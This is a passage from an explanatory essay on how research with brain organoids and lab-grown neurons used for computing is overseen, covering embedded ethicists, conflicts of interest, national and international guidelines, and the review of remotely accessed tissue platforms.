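One reply is that ethicists with university posts don't rely on the company for a living. Another is that they need access, because an outsider can't comment on an unpublished experiment. The 2023 paper offers evidence for both sides. It says donors should be able to negotiate compensation, which could cost Cortical Labs money, but it also opposes "obstructive precautionary measures", which could save the company money. There may be good reasons for the second position, so it doesn't prove that the company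 influenced the ethicists. Still, readers would have more reason to trust such papers if the ethicists' funding came from a common pool that no single company controlled, and if their agreements with the company guaranteed their right to publish criticism.

A related worry is that ethicists lend credibility to a product without changing it. The bioethicist Lomax Boyd, who collaborates with organoid researchers and signed the Declaration, told Undark that it was important to help the public see that the technology "is not Frankenstein". He is right about today's organoids, but a sceptic could answer that reassuring the public is the developers' job. In the same article, Greely says scientists may take ethics seriously because they think a bad outcome would be terrible, because bad headlines would hurt their funding, or both.

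For the tissue, a company's reason for following ethicists' advice matters less than whether the experiment changes. A company that fears bad headlines might follow advice readily, but mostly where outsiders can check. It would therefore help to publish what the ethicists recommended and what the company did about it, including the recommendations it rejected.

Barnes reported in March 2026 that Cortical Labs wasn't yet big enough to have an in-house ethics committee, and that Kagan said it consulted a wide network of scientists and ethicists. The article doesn't name these advisers or mention any power to stop an experiment. An in-house committee wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, since the company would appoint and pay its members. A small company can also get a formal review from outside. Small firms that test drugs on people use outside review boards, and the institutions involved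 in the original DishBrain work had approved it. Cortical Labs could ask an outside committee to review its training protocols, though no law appears to require this.

### Advice without the power to stop

Lunshof told Quanta Magazine that she was not "the ethics police" and did not want a formal oversight role. A critic would see this as the flaw in embedded ethics, because if a laboratory can ignore an ethicist's advice, her presence protects the tissue only when the researchers already want to protect it.

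But giving the embedded ethicist a veto could make her less useful. Lunshof found that regular contact encouraged researchers to consult her when they thought they were entering a grey area. They would have less reason to do that if she could shut down their project.

It makes more sense to give the two jobs to different people. Drug trials already do something similar. Colleagues advise the researchers on the trial's design, while a separate data monitoring committee, whose members have no stake in the drug, reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. The company usually makes the final decision, but it would have trouble explaining to a regulator why it ignored such a recommendation.

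The researchers who wrote about donors in *Nature* in July 2026 also want independent oversight committees dedicated to biocomputing. According to Qazinform, these committees would review projects' ethical implications and the use of existing cell lines. A laboratory could agree beforehand to notify the committee automatically if its measurements crossed a threshold, so the team wouldn't have to decide under pressure whether a result was worrying enough to report.

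Such a committee might struggle to find members. The field is small, and many of its experts have written papers together or have a stake in a company. A committee could recruit neuroscientists who study sleep, anaesthesia or animal pain, who know the measures but have nothing to gain from organoids. They would need time to learn about the tissue, but that is a smaller problem than having a committee that depends on the laboratories it oversees.

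### Talking past each other

Even a well-designed arrangement fails if the two professions don't understand each other's questions. Donald O'Rourke, a neurosurgeon who tests treatments for an aggressive brain cancer on organoids, told Quanta Magazine that the ethics didn't trouble him at all. The cancer kills people in 15 months, and he thinks the value of a better diagnostic tool "solves ethical problems". Most ethicists would agree that this makes the research important, but they would also want to know whether simpler tissue could give the same answer and what the cell donors had agreed to.

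Differences in vocabulary also cause misunderstandings. Smirnova and colleagues ask whether organoids could suffer, but their glossary defines an organoid's "sentience" as basic responsiveness to input such as light or heat. An ethicist who joined their programme and requested a report on sentience might receive a list of responses to stimulation. She would do better to ask which measurements would lead the team to shorten a session, because a neuroscientist can answer that without settling what "sentience" means.

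Neuroscientists and ethicists also share some questions. Insoo Hyun and Lunshof led the Brainstorm Project, a two-year American programme that brought scientists and ethicists together in small groups to decide which issues deserved attention. Hyun's first priority, ahead of consciousness, was to establish whether organoids really model what researchers claim they do. This question is ethical as well as scientific, because if the model is useless, nothing justifies any harm the research causes.

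After Alysson Muotri's group recorded brain-like signals in organoids, he revised the donor consent form to describe them. For the first time, a family refused to take part because of what the form said about organoids. Although the refusal was a setback for recruitment, it means the form gave the family information that mattered to them.

### Guidelines for stem cells and organoids

Groups outside the laboratory can write rules that many laboratories follow, though they can't redesign a particular experiment. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, publishes the best-known guidelines in the field, which aren't law but which funders and journals can require. The 2021 edition exempted most laboratory research on organoids from specialised ethics review, because the society saw no biological evidence that neural organoids were conscious or could feel pain. It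 asked researchers to watch for new issues as organoids matured for longer or as laboratories combined them into assembloids. A flat culture of neurons that plays a game is neither very mature nor an assembloid, so researchers following this advice would have no particular reason to examine it.

China went further in April 2025, when a subcommittee of its National Science and Technology Ethics Committee issued guidelines on human organoids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics believes they are the first in the world specifically on organoid research, though it relied on an English commentary because the guidelines are available only in Chinese. The guidelines contain eight broad requirements, including specialised ethics committees and a form of consent that lets donors opt in again if research takes an unexpected turn. They also add special safeguards for neural organoids. Laboratories must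 use several methods to look for signs of emerging consciousness, including recording the tissue's electrical activity and checking the recordings against other biological markers.

Requiring several methods is sensible, because any one of them could mislead. But the guidelines don't yet include numerical thresholds, as the commentary acknowledges. Without them, one laboratory could treat the regular oscillations of older organoids as a sign of consciousness while another found no such sign in the same recordings. The rule may be more useful at first for collecting data. If many laboratories record the same measures in the same way, researchers will learn what is normal for tissue of a given age, which they need to know before they can set a threshold.

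### The call for a continuing international process

In 2021 an American National Academies report found that existing oversight could address many of the concerns about current and near-future organoids, but that people would have to reassess that oversight if the tissue became much more complex. The science then moved quickly, and in April 2024, according to the Dana Foundation, the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca brought together scientists, ethicists, legal scholars and patient groups. In November 2025 Pașca, Greely and 15 others published an article in *Science* calling for a continuing international process "to watch, and to guide" the field.

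They want a continuing process because each existing body sees too little or meets too rarely. According to the report of the Asilomar Conference, which took place the same month, university boards examine one protocol at a time, professional societies update their guidelines slowly, and national academies produce reports only when someone pays for them. If ten laboratories each added one feature to the organoid that the previous one published, every committee would see a small change to an established method, and nobody would have the job of comparing the tenth organoid with the first.

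Seventy people attended the conference, and its seven working groups arrived at similar principles. They wanted oversight that is simple, adaptable and transparent, with patients as partners and funding committed for five to ten years. They also wanted it to be international and decentralised, so that no one region's ethics prevailed everywhere. This is somewhat at odds with the *Science* article, which, according to the Nuffield Council's summary, suggests more centralised oversight. The two could be compatible if a single body followed the research worldwide while each region set its own limits, although a laboratory that disliked one region's limits could then move to another.

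The organisers' report describes "remarkable convergence" at the meeting. KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) gives a more mixed account. Scientists and patient advocates often emphasised speed, while bioethicists were more likely to talk about guardrails, but everyone agreed on keeping the public informed. Both accounts can be true, since people who disagree about how fast to go may still agree that the work needs oversight. The harder disagreements will come when the guidelines have to specify which tissues or experiments need special review.

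That work has barely started, and almost a year after the *Science* article it has not yet produced guidelines. Worldview Studio, an organisation that has taken on the next stage, has outlined a process of two to three years to produce draft guidelines and a system for monitoring the field. In October 2026, Montojo (2026) called the conference report a starting point in *From Principles to Practice*. She is the president of the Dana Foundation, which helped to pay for the meeting, and she said the foundation would next help to turn the principles into practical guidance.

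Pașca convened both meetings, and his laboratory makes some of the assembloids that most need discussion, including the model of the pain pathway. To his credit, he invited people who might want to restrict that work. A permanent body would still need a chair whose research doesn't depend on its decisions.

### The British alliance

Britain is the first place to try something similar nationally. Its Human Tissue Act of 2004 doesn't cover material that laboratories create from human cells outside the body, so no regulator is clearly responsible for neural organoids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics heard from people who must make decisions about this research and don't always feel confident doing so, but it considers a new statute premature.

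The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended instead that regulators, funders, tissue banks, journal editors and neuroscientists form an alliance to write guidance. The guidance should include a shared definition of sentience and a list of features that may indicate it, building on the Council's warning signs. It should also cover consent and animal welfare, and be useful to companies as well as universities. The Council wants companies to log their organoid projects too. A national register would be harder to set up, because no existing body is an obvious choice to host it and nobody could force laboratories to contribute.

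Organisations have acted quickly on the Council's main proposal. In July 2026 the British Neuroscience Association (2026) reported that a meeting of interested organisations had agreed to establish the alliance. On 29 October the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026) that it would convene and lead the group, which includes the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority and the government's advisers on animals in science. The alliance will consider organoids combined with computers, as well as "related models and technologies", which could include flat cultures, though the announcement doesn't mention them.

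The guidance will be voluntary, but some members of an alliance like this can put pressure on laboratories that ignore it. Funders can refuse grants, journals can reject papers and tissue banks can decline to supply cells. This works well on university laboratories, which need all three, but might have little effect on companies that don't. According to Barnes, Cortical Labs grows its neurons from the blood of its own donors, one of whom is the company's founder. It sells its machine directly to customers, and it announced the *Doom* result in a video. Such companies will need another reason to follow the guidance, such as customers or investors who ask whether they do.

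### Who reviews a remote experiment?

Remote platforms make responsibility even harder to assign. In the Braille study, the organoids were in Switzerland and the researchers were in Bristol. A platform's customers can live anywhere, and the cells may come from a donor in a third country. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found that FinalSpark's users don't have to disclose what they intend to do with the organoids. Cortical Labs also offers access to its cells over the internet.

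The Council's recommendations cover part of this. A British university that followed them would log a project even if the tissue was abroad, because the logging recommendation applies to using organoids as well as creating them. A private customer with no institution would have nowhere to log one. The Council also wants British tissue banks to refuse requests from abroad if the intended research would be unlawful or unethical in Britain. This covers cells that leave the country, but not a British user who remotely stimulates cells already abroad.

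The company that runs the platform is in the best position to check how customers use it. It can ask customers for their purpose before they begin, and its software handles every pulse they send. A customer could lie about the purpose, but would have more trouble hiding a week of random high-voltage stimulation. However, the company earns money from these customers and may not want to question them. It could instead keep the stimulation records and let an outside reviewer examine a sample. Only unusual requests, such as training that lasts for months or stimulation above a set limit, would need review in advance.

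Existing laws don't require any of this. Barnes cites America's Biosecure Act as a sign that governments have begun to regulate the field. As he describes it, the Act lets the government cut off "biotechnology companies of concern" from federal purchases, grants and contracts, so a company could comply fully without anyone asking what its customers do to the neurons.
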